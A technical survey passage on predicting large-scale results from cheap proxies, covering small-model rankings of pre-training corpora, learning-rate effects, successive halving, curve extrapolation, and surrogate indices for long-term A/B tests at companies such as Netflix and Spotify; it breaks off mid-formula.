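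The true ranking of the 25 corpora came from the billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Ranking the corpora with 150-million-parameter models instead put about 80% of the 300 pairs in the right order, compared with half for guessing. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter model needs about 2% as much as a billion-parameter one.

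Let $s$ be the standard deviation of true quality across the corpora and $e$ that of the small models' errors. If both are normally distributed, the expected share of pairs in the right order is

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{s}{e}.$$

An 80% share corresponds to $s/e\approx1.4$. By the shrinkage formula from the first section, the highest-scoring corpus would have, on average, about 81% of the best corpus's lead over an average one. Some of the remaining errors are due to chance, since billion-parameter models trained on the same corpus with different seeds can differ by a couple of points.

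Small models often do no better than chance on a benchmark, so their accuracy is little help in judging the text they were trained on. Magnusson and colleagues often got better predictions from the probability a model gives the correct answer. Suppose a model trained on corpus A gives the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of 15%, and one trained on corpus B gives it 25%, while both give 40% to the same wrong answer. Both models get the question wrong, so their accuracy is the same, but the probabilities suggest that corpus B is better.

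On many benchmarks, using these probabilities either widened the spread between corpora or reduced the noise between seeds, either of which raises $s/e$. On two programming benchmarks, the share of pairs of corpora ranked in the right order rose from about chance to 80%. Using the probabilities didn't help on two maths benchmarks. Across five benchmarks, including the two for programming, results from models trained with 0.01% of the target compute were enough to rank more than 80% of pairs correctly.

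Accuracy again tends to predict better than the probability of the correct answer once the small models use more than about a tenth of the target compute. This is probably because the probability of the correct answer doesn't measure how probable the wrong answers are. Training on text about the right subject can make all four options more probable without helping the model choose between them.

A developer can also train several small sizes on each corpus, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate it to the full size. In principle, this can reveal that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at a single size can't. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking at one size. The curves often crossed, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise.

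### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

*DataDecide* used the same training settings for all models of a given size, whatever the corpus. Developers normally tune a large model's settings to its training text. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that a small model should predict the best result each corpus can produce with settings tuned to it. They completed more than 20,000 training runs on 23 corpora, which differed in how the text was selected, cleaned and mixed. They tuned the larger models, with up to a billion parameters, separately for each corpus.

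The learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, affected the rankings more than any other setting. With the usual learning rates, the Spearman correlation between the small models' ranking and that of a larger tuned model stayed below 0.75, where 1 means the same order. With rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three small models tested. If the values are normally distributed, these correlations mean that the small models ordered about 78% and 88% of pairs correctly, so the lower rates removed nearly half of the mistakes.

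In one case, a 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on DCLM, a widely used corpus, than on a version with more of the duplicate text removed. With a slightly higher learning rate, it did better on the version with less duplicate text.

A single update shows how this can happen. Write $\eta$ for the learning rate. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, changes on the validation text by about

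$$-\eta a+\frac{\eta^2}{2}c.$$

Here $a$ measures how far an update that helps on the training text also helps on the validation text, and $c$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in that direction. Suppose corpus A has $a=1$ and $c=10$, while corpus B has $a=0.8$ and $c=4$. At a learning rate of $\eta=0.01$, the loss falls by 0.0095 with A and 0.0078 with B, so A looks better, but at $\eta=0.1$ it falls by 0.05 with A and 0.06 with B. When the learning rate is very small, only $a$ matters, and $a$ tends to rank corpora the same way whatever the model's size.

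This explains why rankings at different rates disagree, but not why the ranking at a very small rate should match the one after tuning. In the example, each corpus does best at $\eta=a/c$, where the loss falls by $a^2/2c$. The fall is 0.05 for A and 0.08 for B, so tuning would favour B. To support their claim that the two rankings match, Wang and colleagues give experiments, in which the losses at a very small rate closely tracked the tuned ones, and a proof for a much simpler kind of model.

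One recommendation is to train the small models at learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The models then learn less, but developers only need them to rank the corpora. When small models trained at the usual rates were used to choose the top few corpora for full-size training, the final loss could be more than 0.25 higher than the best corpus would have given. An increase of 0.25 is equivalent to making each correct next token 22% less probable.

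### When small models mislead

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, looked for the size at which small models stop being useful. They trained small models on ten selections of text and compared their losses with those of 760-million-parameter models. The losses of models with 57 million parameters, which needed 175 times less compute, generally tracked those of the larger models closely. Models with 40 million parameters, which needed 370 times less, still tracked them closely on four of six tests, but correlated poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. Some of the ten selections came from entirely different sources, such as Wikipedia. Differences that large are probably easier to detect than those between two versions of the same web crawl.

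Much smaller models can help choose a training recipe if the measurement is good enough. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, run a small model on a solution written by a much stronger one, since a model that can't solve a problem may still predict much of a good solution. They check whether each token in the solution is among the five that the small model ranks as most probable at that point, and they give common tokens more weight.

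With this measure, 4-million-parameter models ranked more than 85% of the DataDecide pairs correctly, using about 1/100,000 of the target compute. Benchmark accuracy needed more than a tenth of the target compute to do as well, so the reported saving is about 10,000 times. Patel and colleagues tried 80 measures, and none was best for every purpose. They chose this one after seeing how each did on the same 25 corpora, so the optimiser's curse probably inflates the 85% somewhat. The saving would also be smaller compared with the answer probabilities in *DataDecide*, which already needed far less compute than accuracy did.

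Tests on small models can also show which training recipe is better but give a wrong estimate of how much better it is. Wen and colleagues compared optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates. In models of about 100 million parameters, the best new optimisers reached the same loss as the standard one, AdamW, with 29% fewer tokens (a 1.4-fold speedup). At 1.2 billion parameters, they needed only 9% fewer (a 1.1-fold speedup). The new optimisers can need up to 10% more computing per update, which could cancel the smaller saving. Many earlier claims of a twofold speedup came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW.

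Choosing a recipe on a somewhat smaller model seems fairly safe. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found almost identical rankings of optimisers at 124 million and 210 million parameters. But a good recipe can look useless on a small model. A developer who had tried DeepSeek's reinforcement learning only on its 7- and 16-billion-parameter models would have dropped it.

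### Stopping the worst runs early

Instead of shrinking the model, a developer can shorten the runs. Successive halving is the standard algorithm for deciding which runs to continue. Despite its name, it often keeps a third of the candidates in each round instead of half. With 27 configurations, meaning 27 combinations of settings, and a full run of 27 units of training, it works as follows:

1. Train all 27 configurations for 1 unit and rank them by their current loss.
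2. Train the best 9 for 3 units and rank them again.
3. Train the best 3 for 9 units.
4. Train the best one for the full 27 units.

If each round starts training afresh, it uses 27 units and the total is 108, compared with 27 × 27 = 729 for training every configuration in full. If the surviving runs continue from where they stopped, the total is 81. The developer doesn't get the final model any sooner, however, because the winner still has to complete 27 units.

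The algorithm relies on the configurations that look best early also being the best at the end. Suppose two configurations have these losses, which follow the invented formulas $2.8+0.4/t$ and $2.5+1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ units:

| Units of training | Fast starter | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 3.08 |
| 9 | 2.84 | 2.83 |
| 27 | 2.81 | 2.69 |

The slow starter ends up clearly better but is behind for most of the first 9 units. If at least nine of the other configurations resemble the fast starter, the algorithm discards the slow starter in the first round and never measures its later performance.

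In a test reported in *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, successive halving did considerably worse at choosing among learning algorithms whose curves often cross than among those whose curves rarely do. The damaging crossings seemed to happen very early.

In reinforcement learning, an early lead may also be luck, because the same method can succeed with one random seed and stall with another. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a preliminary study of successive halving, with 30 runs per task, that examines how the summary used for each run's progress affects which runs are kept.

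One protection is to judge fewer candidates after longer trials. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that Hyperband runs successive halving several times, each with a different balance between the number of candidates and the length of the trials. In the example, it might also start 9 configurations at 3 units each and 3 at 9 units each. If the slow starter were among those 3, it would survive its first test. Another protection is to use earlier knowledge about which settings tend to work. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) combines this knowledge with the new results and keeps the configurations with the best combined estimates.

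The simplest protection is to keep more candidates to the end. *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues, 2025) reports thousands of simulated searches using real training curves from models that predict clicks on advertisements. Each search started with 256 candidates, made no cuts until 10% of the training was complete, and then kept half the candidates at each cut. When 32 or more candidates finished training, the search found the best one in all 100 trials for each type of model.

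### Why a good start can be a bad sign

The learning rate makes slow starters common. Each update uses a random sample of the data, so the parameters keep bouncing around their best values, and a higher rate makes them bounce further. Lowering the rate reduces the bouncing and therefore the loss almost at once, but it also slows further progress. Developers usually keep the rate high for much of a run and then lower it, which they call learning-rate decay.

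Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, analysed this with a simple model in which the loss is a sum of separate parts, each with its own curvature $h$. With the amount of noise they used in their experiment, an update changes the expected size of one part from $\ell$ to

$$(1-\eta h)^2\,\ell+\tfrac12\eta^2h^2.$$

The first term is progress, and the second is the bouncing. For example, a loss might have a steep part with $h=1$ and a shallow part with $h=0.001$. After training at $\eta=0.5$, the steep part has fallen to 0.17, where the two terms balance, but the shallow part is still at 1.00. Over the next 100 updates, cutting the rate to 0.05 lowers the total loss from 1.17 to 1.00, while keeping it at 0.5 lowers the loss only to 1.07. Cutting the rate therefore looks better after 100 updates.

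After 5,000 updates, the run with the early cut has a loss of 0.62 because the shallow part has hardly moved. A run that stays at 0.5 and makes the same cut only for the last 100 updates reaches a loss of 0.02.

Wu and colleagues call the preference for the early cut short-horizon bias. They tested it on a problem with 1,000 parts, using 250 updates. Choosing the learning rate and momentum that most reduced the loss at the next update gave a final loss of 63.86. The best fixed settings gave 42.19, and a schedule tuned for the final loss gave 4.25. When they removed the noise, the best choice for the next update was also the best for the long run, so the bias depends on noise. It also depends on the parts having different curvatures.

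They then tuned the learning rate decay schedule of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, judging it after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 updates. The schedule tuned on 100 updates lowered the learning rate far too quickly. After 20,000 updates, its training loss was more than 1,000 times higher than that of the schedule tuned on all 20,000. The schedules differed less in the share of digits misread.

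Learning-rate decay also makes large-model recipes harder to compare. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimisers can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so a ranking made partway through training may not match the final one.

### Predicting the rest of the curve

If the problem is that current losses mislead, a developer can try to predict the final loss instead. A common formula for the loss after $D$ tokens is

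$$L(D)=L_0+A\,D^{-\gamma},$$

where $L_0$ is the level the loss approaches and $A$ and $\gamma$ describe how it falls. The two invented curves above have this form. Without noise, their values at 1, 3 and 9 units would be enough to work out the three constants for each curve and predict that the slow starter would finish well ahead.

Extrapolating real loss curves takes more data. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes fitting the formula to a 2-billion-parameter model's loss over its first 120 billion training tokens, then predicting the loss at about 200 billion. The predictions were close for three of the four learning rates. At the lowest rate, the model learned so slowly that its curve had not begun to flatten by 120 billion tokens, and the formula predicted too steep a fall.

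Very early measurements can mislead in the same way at any learning rate. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the rate at which a language model's loss falls typically drops abruptly early in training. Suppose the loss after $t$ updates is proportional to $t^{-0.3}$ until it reaches 4 at 1,000 updates, and proportional to $t^{-0.05}$ after that. Extending the early trend to 100,000 updates would give a loss of 1.0, but the true value would be 3.2. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses the early slope more safely, as one input to a system that predicts fine-tuning results from a short trial run.

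Noise can also make extrapolation less accurate. In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), extrapolation predicted the final losses much better than the current losses did in three of four tuning experiments. It had a large error with one model whose curves were very noisy and which used an unusually large batch of data for each update. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that in reinforcement learning on maths problems, curves fitted to the first 30% of a run closely matched the rest.

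A good fit matters only if it leads to a better choice of recipe. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) tests this for the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. A longer warm-up slows early progress but can pay off in a long run. The paper fits curves to three runs of up to 20,000 updates and uses them to choose warm-ups for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 updates. On average, the final loss was 0.0028 above that of the best available warm-up, compared with 0.0091 for the best of the simpler rules. The differences are small, but extrapolation consistently led to better choices.

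Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 updates of a 7-billion-parameter model's pre-training to predict its benchmark accuracy after 1.4 million. Predictions based on their measure of how well a model follows expert solutions had an average error of 2.4 percentage points across ten benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for those based on the loss and 5.5 for those based on compute alone. Their measure gave the most accurate predictions on only five of the ten. Because all the data came from one training run, the test can't show whether the method would choose the better of two recipes.

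Predicting final results also takes compute. Lin and colleagues used predictions to decide which runs successive halving should keep. Their method learned from 8 to 64 complete curves, and the compute for those curves would have been more useful for training more candidates to the end. They suggest that reusing curves from earlier projects could avoid this extra compute, but they didn't test it.

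### Gradients that include later effects

Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rate by calculating how a small change to it would affect the loss at the end of a trial run. For a long run, this takes a lot of computing and allows only one adjustment per run. Developers can instead divide the run into short pieces and adjust the rate after each one, but this brings back the short-horizon bias. Suppose a higher learning rate in the first of ten pieces raises the loss by 0.10 in that piece and lowers it by 0.05 in each of the other nine. The higher rate reduces the total loss across the ten pieces by 0.35, but a method that measures only the loss in the first piece will lower the rate.

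Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, found a way to include the later effects. Their method, PES, works as follows:

1. It runs $N$ copies of the training side by side.
2. At the start of each piece, it changes the setting in every copy by a small random amount $\epsilon_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$.
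3. It keeps a running total $\xi_i$ of all the random changes that copy $i$ has had so far.
4. At the end of the piece, it uses each copy's loss $L_i$ to estimate the gradient as

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i L_i.$$

5. It adjusts the setting and continues every copy from where it stopped.

The older method uses only the latest change, $\epsilon_i$, instead of the running total, $\xi_i$. With the running total, a low loss in the fifth piece also counts in favour of the changes made in the first four. In the example, the later reductions of 0.05 gradually outweigh the initial increase.

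The estimate is unbiased for a slightly smoothed version of the loss if the setting itself doesn't change during the run. PES does change it, so part of each copy's history reflects old settings, and the adjustments must be small to keep the resulting error low. The running total also gets noisier as the number of pieces grows. Vicol, Kolter and Swersky (2023), in *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single*, prevented this by giving each copy one random change for the whole run. Their proof that this estimate is unbiased covers only quadratic problems.

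The recent studies of language-model pre-training described above didn't use these methods. Wen and colleagues tuned their optimisers by trying many values of each setting. In December 2025, Wang and colleagues mentioned gradient-based tuning only as possible future work.

### Whether to shrink the model or the run

A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, uses 1% of the compute of a full-size run. A developer could instead use that compute for the first 1% of the full-size run. The better surrogate depends on how the recipes differ.

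When recipes differ only in their training text, comparing them with shorter runs seems to work about as well as comparing them with smaller models. In *DataDecide*, partly trained larger models ranked the corpora as well as fully trained smaller ones that had used the same compute. All models of one size followed the same learning-rate schedule, so stopping early probably affected every corpus in much the same way and left their order unchanged.

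Stopping trials early is riskier when the recipes differ in learning rate, warm-up or optimiser, because these settings change how much early progress a run gives up for later gains. Short trials predictably favour low learning rates and early decay. A developer can reduce this bias by letting every trial finish its own learning-rate decay before comparing the results. The surviving runs then can't continue from where they stopped, because their learning rates are already too low. They have to start afresh or go back to a checkpoint from before the decay, which uses up some of the compute that successive halving saved.

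The best optimiser can depend on the length of the run, even when every run completes its learning-rate decay. Wen and colleagues compared only finished runs and found that Muon was best when models were trained on relatively few tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight or more times the standard amount.

Errors from a change of scale are harder to predict. The advantage of the new optimisers shrank steadily as models grew, while DeepSeek's reinforcement learning became useful only in larger models. Repeating the comparison at two or three model sizes can reveal a steady trend but may miss a sudden change beyond the largest size tested. Both kinds of error are biases, so running more seeds won't correct them.

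The target models in these studies were also far smaller than the largest models. They had about 1 billion parameters in the comparisons of corpora and 1.2 billion in the comparison of optimisers, while DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion. A developer who uses such rankings to plan a model of that size is assuming that they will still hold when the parameter count grows by a further factor of more than 500.

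## Predicting the long-term value of changes to recommenders and chatbots

A company that wants to change a recommender, the program that picks which videos or articles each person sees, usually runs an A/B test. It gives the new version to a random group of users, leaves the rest on the old one and compares the two groups. Companies can test changes to chatbots in the same way. They care most about what users do over the following months or years, but *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that typical tests last between three days and three months. Large platforms run at least 10,000 tests a year, so they can't follow most of them for long and have to forecast long-term effects from early results, as developers do when they stop unpromising training runs early.

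### How a surrogate index recovers the long-term effect

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, make this forecast by combining two sets of records. In the test, the company knows which version each user had and what the user did in the first weeks, but not the long-term outcome. In its historical records, it knows what earlier users did in their first weeks and what they did later. The surrogate index is the average long-term outcome of earlier users with the same early behaviour:

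$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}_H[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x].$$

Here $Y$ is the long-term outcome, $S$ is the short-term measurements, $X$ is what the company knew about a user beforehand, and $H$ marks the historical records. The company calculates the index for everyone in the test and compares the two groups' averages.

Suppose a chatbot company finds that 80% of subscribers who visit on at least ten days of their first month still subscribe a year later, compared with 40% of the others. It then tests a better search feature. After a month, 60% of users with the feature are frequent visitors, compared with 50% of those without it. The average index, which is the predicted share still subscribed after a year, is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64% with the feature and 60% without it. The company can therefore predict a gain of four percentage points eleven months before it can measure the actual change.

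The prediction is right on average under three assumptions. Let $W$ be 1 for users with the new version and 0 for the others. Let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be the outcomes a user would have with and without the new version, and define $S(1)$ and $S(0)$ in the same way. The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and $\mid$ means "among people with the same".

- Unconfoundedness: among users with the same $X$, which version a user gets has nothing to do with how that user would respond. In symbols, $W\perp\big(Y(0),Y(1),S(0),S(1)\big)\mid X$ in the test. Random assignment guarantees this.
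- Surrogacy: once one knows a user's early behaviour, knowing the version tells one nothing more about the outcome. In symbols, $W\perp Y\mid S,X$ in the test.
- Comparability: the same early behaviour leads to the same outcomes in the test as in the historical records. With $P$ for the set of records a person comes from, $P\perp Y\mid S,X$.

Every kind of user must also have some chance of getting either version, and the historical records must cover the early behaviour seen in the test.

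Write $E$ for averages in the test. The average outcome if everyone had the new version is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_E[Y(1)\mid X]&=\mathbb{E}_E[Y\mid W=1,X]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_E\big[\,\mathbb{E}_E[Y\mid S,W=1,X]\,\big|\,W=1,X\big]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_E\big[\,\mathbb{E}_E[Y\mid S,X]\,\big|\,W=1,X\big]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_E\big[\,\mu(S,X)\,\big|\,W=1,X\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses unconfoundedness, which lets the users who got the new version represent all users. The second averages first among users with the same early behaviour and then across all early behaviours. The third uses surrogacy to drop $W$, and the fourth uses comparability to replace an average from the test with one from the historical records. The same steps work for $W=0$. Subtracting the $W=0$ result and averaging over $X$ gives the long-term effect on the left and the difference in the average index on the right.

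The index can even give a more precise estimate than the real outcome, because it leaves out the variation in $Y$ that early behaviour doesn't predict, which under these assumptions is only noise.

### When more visits mean fewer subscribers

The company can't test surrogacy or comparability with these two sets of records, because they don't include both the version and the outcome for any one person. If surrogacy fails badly enough, the index can predict a gain from a change that does harm, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

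Suppose the same company tests extra notifications. Half of its subscribers find the chatbot useful. They visit often, and 80% of them stay for a year. The other half visit rarely, and 40% stay. The notifications bring 40% of the second group back often enough to count as frequent visitors, but don't make the chatbot more useful to them. The notifications also annoy everyone, which lowers retention by five percentage points in both groups.

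| | Without notifications | With notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent visitors | 50% | 70% |
| Retention predicted by the index | 60% | 68% |
| True retention | 60% | 55% |

The index predicts that notifications will raise retention by eight points, but they lower it by five. Among frequent visitors, retention is 80% without notifications and 64% with them. Surrogacy fails because retention still depends on whether users get notifications, even after accounting for visits.

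The 13-point error has two causes. Eight points come from a hidden common cause, since finding the chatbot useful makes people both visit and stay, but visiting doesn't itself make them stay. The other five come from annoyance, which affects retention by a route other than visits. More measurements can reduce the first part of the error. If the company counted only visits that a notification didn't prompt, the index would predict no change, which is closer to the truth but still too favourable. In a similar example from Athey and colleagues, an index based on clicks may work for informative advertisements but fail for clickbait, and adding time spent on the seller's website should reduce the error.

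*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) proposes a way to correct for hidden common causes, using two extra measurements that reflect the hidden factor in different ways, such as a test score from before a training course and a survey of motivation after it. The method's estimates came close to the true results of a job-training programme in cases where the ordinary index was biased. It can't correct for a direct effect like the annoyance, because no dataset records both the version and the outcome.

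Athey and colleagues show that if surrogacy is the only assumption that fails, and the new version changes the outcome by at most $c$ among people with the same early behaviour, the true effect lies within $c$ of the estimate. A company has to assume a value for $c$ based on other evidence, such as earlier tests that it followed to the end.

### Testing the index on job training and newspaper discounts

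Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of data on its participants. They set aside the long-term results from one county, Riverside, and built the index from three other places. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The effect over the first six quarters was 11.7 points, so treating it as the long-term effect would have nearly doubled the estimated benefit. The index gave an estimate of 6.1 points using the same six quarters, but 1.1 using only one quarter, so the early period has to be long enough. They could judge that six quarters were enough because they already knew the nine-year effect, and they suggest building a library of indices that have passed such tests for particular kinds of programme.

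In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), Yang, Eckles and colleagues used the index to choose which digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. The newspaper wanted to keep its subscribers, and in August 2018 it cut the price for 806 of about 45,000 of them from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. Yang and colleagues predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and from how many articles each subscriber read in 20 sections of the website. They then learned a policy, which here is a rule for choosing who is offered the discount.

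Eighteen months after the experiment began, they could compare this policy with one learned from the actual 18-month revenue:

- The policy from the index earned $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more.
- The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers.
- Policies learned from the index beat giving no discounts when they used two to six months of data, but not when they used only one. After one month, the discount was still running, and nobody had yet reacted to the return of the full price.
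- Policies that simply maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving no discounts.

The last result makes sense because early revenue includes the whole cost of the discount but only part of its benefit. The discount costs $15.52 within eight weeks, while a subscriber who stays because of it pays that back over a much longer time.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the index performed about as well as the true outcome and rule out large losses. That seems fair for this experiment, though a loss of $24 per subscriber would not be trivial. They used the index itself to project a gain from the policy of $40 per subscriber over three years, and a total of $4–5 million for this experiment and a larger one in 2019, so the 18-month comparison supports these figures only indirectly. They also warn that the results may not apply to other subscription businesses,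 especially those that try very different offers.

Choosing a policy is easier than estimating an effect. If a discount would raise one subscriber's long-term revenue by $40 and the index predicts $10, the newspaper still correctly offers the discount. An error costs the newspaper money only when the predicted effect has the wrong sign, as it did with the notifications.

### Two weeks of data at Netflix

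In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked a simple surrogate index on 1,098 changed versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The index used a daily measure from each of the first 14 days to predict that measure's average over 63 days. They counted a version as worth launching if its effect was positive and statistically significant.

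The index and the 63-day result led to the same decision about 95% of the time. Of the versions that the index favoured, 79% also passed on the 63-day result, a figure called precision. Of the versions that passed on the 63-day result, the index found 65%, called recall. For every 1,000 versions, these three figures imply roughly the following:

| | Passes on the 63-day result | Doesn't pass |
|---|---|---|
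| Index favours launch | 62 | 17 |
| Index doesn't favour launch | 34 | 887 |

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most versions aren't worth launching and a company that launched nothing would agree with the 63-day result about 90% of the time. The precision and recall are more informative, and the recall shows that the index misses about a third of the good versions. Its mistakes were mostly harmless, however, and it never favoured a version whose 63-day effect was significantly negative.

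Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that faster tests are probably worth the missed versions. With a recall of 65%, Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests to get the same gains, but shorter tests could allow up to four times as many. The calculation assumes that the additional ideas would be as good as the existing ones, that the gains from different launches add up, and that extra tests cost very little. The first assumption is doubtful if a company already tests its best ideas.

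The agreement also overstates how well two weeks of data predict the two-month result. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, and both figures come from the same users, so a chance difference between the groups at the start affects both. Even 63 days is short for a company that wants to know who will subscribe next year.

### What companies have seen in longer tests

The account by Sigerson and colleagues, from August 2026, covers far more companies but is less systematic. It came from a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants said that the short-term and long-term effects of a change rarely go in opposite directions. Microsoft, for instance, had reported in 2012 that it couldn't find one experiment where a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

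The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content, aggressive charging in games, and prices. Several resemble the invented case of the notifications:

- Facebook began sending only the more relevant notifications. People spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group.
- Facebook removed some quality measures, including one against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month their activity was higher by most measures, and after two years it was lower.
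- YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.
- Bing, Microsoft's search engine, deliberately made its results worse. Users put more effort into refining their searches, but gradually came back less often.

Even when an effect keeps its direction, its size can change a lot over time. A new badge at Pinterest raised daily users by 7% at first, but the increase later shrank to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, showing more advertisements could have more than twice the effect after a year as after two months.

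Participants found it hard to improve on the simplest index, the short-term value of the outcome itself. Managers also want to know why an index moved, and they lose trust in complicated ones that nobody can explain. But simple indices work poorly for rare events, such as booking a holiday, and for radically new products.

Many participants also doubted that historical records could ever satisfy the assumptions of the surrogate index, because people with more free time visit more and stay longer, whatever the company does. They preferred to learn from past experiments, by checking whether the changes that raised a short-term measure also raised the long-term one. But this check can mislead when both effects are measured on the same users. Suppose a company runs 100 tests of changes that do nothing. By chance, some test groups will have a larger share of enthusiastic users, who visit more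 and stay longer, so visits and retention will seem to rise together across the tests. One remedy is to split each test's users into two halves at random, measure the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other, and compare the two effects across tests.

A relationship between short-term and long-term measures in past experiments can also stop holding once a company starts to exploit it. One participant gave the example of engagement after seven days, which might predict engagement after 60 days in past tests but stop doing so when a team raises it by sending a notification every seventh day. Reversals are rare in ordinary tests, but this is therefore only weak evidence that they will be rare among changes chosen because they raise the short-term measure.

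Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually end tests of obviously bad changes early, so the long tests that exist are not a fair sample. The participants thought published reports exaggerate how common reversals are, because reversals make more interesting papers. Nearly all the examples come from recommenders, search engines and advertising, and they say only that chatbots may have a similar problem. They recommend most firmly that companies run at least a few long experiments, since a company can't validate an index without them.

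### Updating a forecast as results arrive

A company can start with an early forecast and update its choices as later results arrive. A *bandit* algorithm repeatedly picks among several options and shifts towards those that do well, while still trying some whose value is uncertain. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) presents one designed for podcast recommendations at Spotify, where the aim is to find shows that people return to over two months. Waiting two months to judge each new show would be slow, and judging by first clicks would favour shows that people try only once.

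Their method forecasts each show's final result, estimates the forecast's uncertainty, and updates both as partial results arrive. In an invented example, past shows average 10 listening days per user over two months, with a standard deviation of 4 days between shows, and first-week results have a correlation of 0.8 with final ones. If everything is normally distributed and the audience is large, a new show whose first week is one standard deviation above average gets a forecast of 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2 days. The uncertainty falls from 4 to $4\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=2.4$ days. If one-month results have a correlation of 0.95 with final ones, and the show is still one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 13.8 days and the uncertainty falls to 1.2. After two months, the actual result replaces the forecast.

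Later results therefore correct a misleading first week and limit the damage it does, but only for shows that the algorithm keeps recommending. The algorithm can still drop a good show that starts slowly, as successive halving can. It learns faster when early results reveal more about the final one, and the paper proves a bound on its losses that depends on how much they reveal.

Spotify compared the method with its alternatives in a two-month A/B test on hundreds of millions of users. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports substantial improvements over both using short-term measures and waiting for the full result, and Spotify then adopted the method for its podcast recommendations. A live test is stronger evidence than a simulation, but this evidence comes from the company itself. The first version, *Impatient Bandits* (2023), came with software and an artificial dataset because the real listening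 data are confidential. Outsiders can therefore check the algorithm but not the result on podcasts.

Yang and colleagues also kept learning during *The Boston Globe* experiments. They re-estimated the best policy on many resampled versions of their data. If a discount looked best for a subscriber in 70% of them, that subscriber had a 70% chance of getting some offer in the second experiment. The offer was equally likely to be any of four discounts, a $20 gift card or just a thank-you email. This randomisation gave up a little revenue to get fresh comparisons in case subscribers' behaviour changed.

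### Measuring the outcome where it could change the choice

Sometimes the true outcome is available but expensive, for example because someone has to interview the user. In October 2026, Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, proposed a bandit that decides when to pay for it. In each round, the algorithm picks an action, sees a free surrogate, and then decides whether to measure the outcome. Two considerations set the probability of measuring:

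- Whether the candidate policies disagree about what to do. If every policy would have recommended the same video, its outcome can't show which policy is better.
- How uncertain the outcome still is after the surrogate. If someone closed the video after one second, there is little left to learn by measuring more.

Measuring only some outcomes could bias the comparison between policies, so the algorithm corrects for it. Let $h$ be the outcome predicted from the surrogate, $Y$ the true outcome, $\rho$ the probability of measuring it, and $Q$ equal to 1 if the algorithm measures it and 0 otherwise. The algorithm learns from

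$$\Phi=h+\frac{Q}{\rho}(Y-h).$$

Suppose the prediction is 0.8, the truth is 0.6 and the algorithm measures a quarter of such cases. It records 0.8 + 4 × (−0.2) = 0 when it measures and 0.8 when it doesn't. The average is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, the true value. This holds for any prediction $h$, so bad predictions make the results noisier without biasing them. The noise is largest where $\rho$ is small and the prediction is poor, so the algorithm measures more often where predictions are poor.

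Lee and Kosorok prove that the total loss compared with the best candidate policy is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{KT\log N}\,\left(1+\sqrt{T/B}\right)$$

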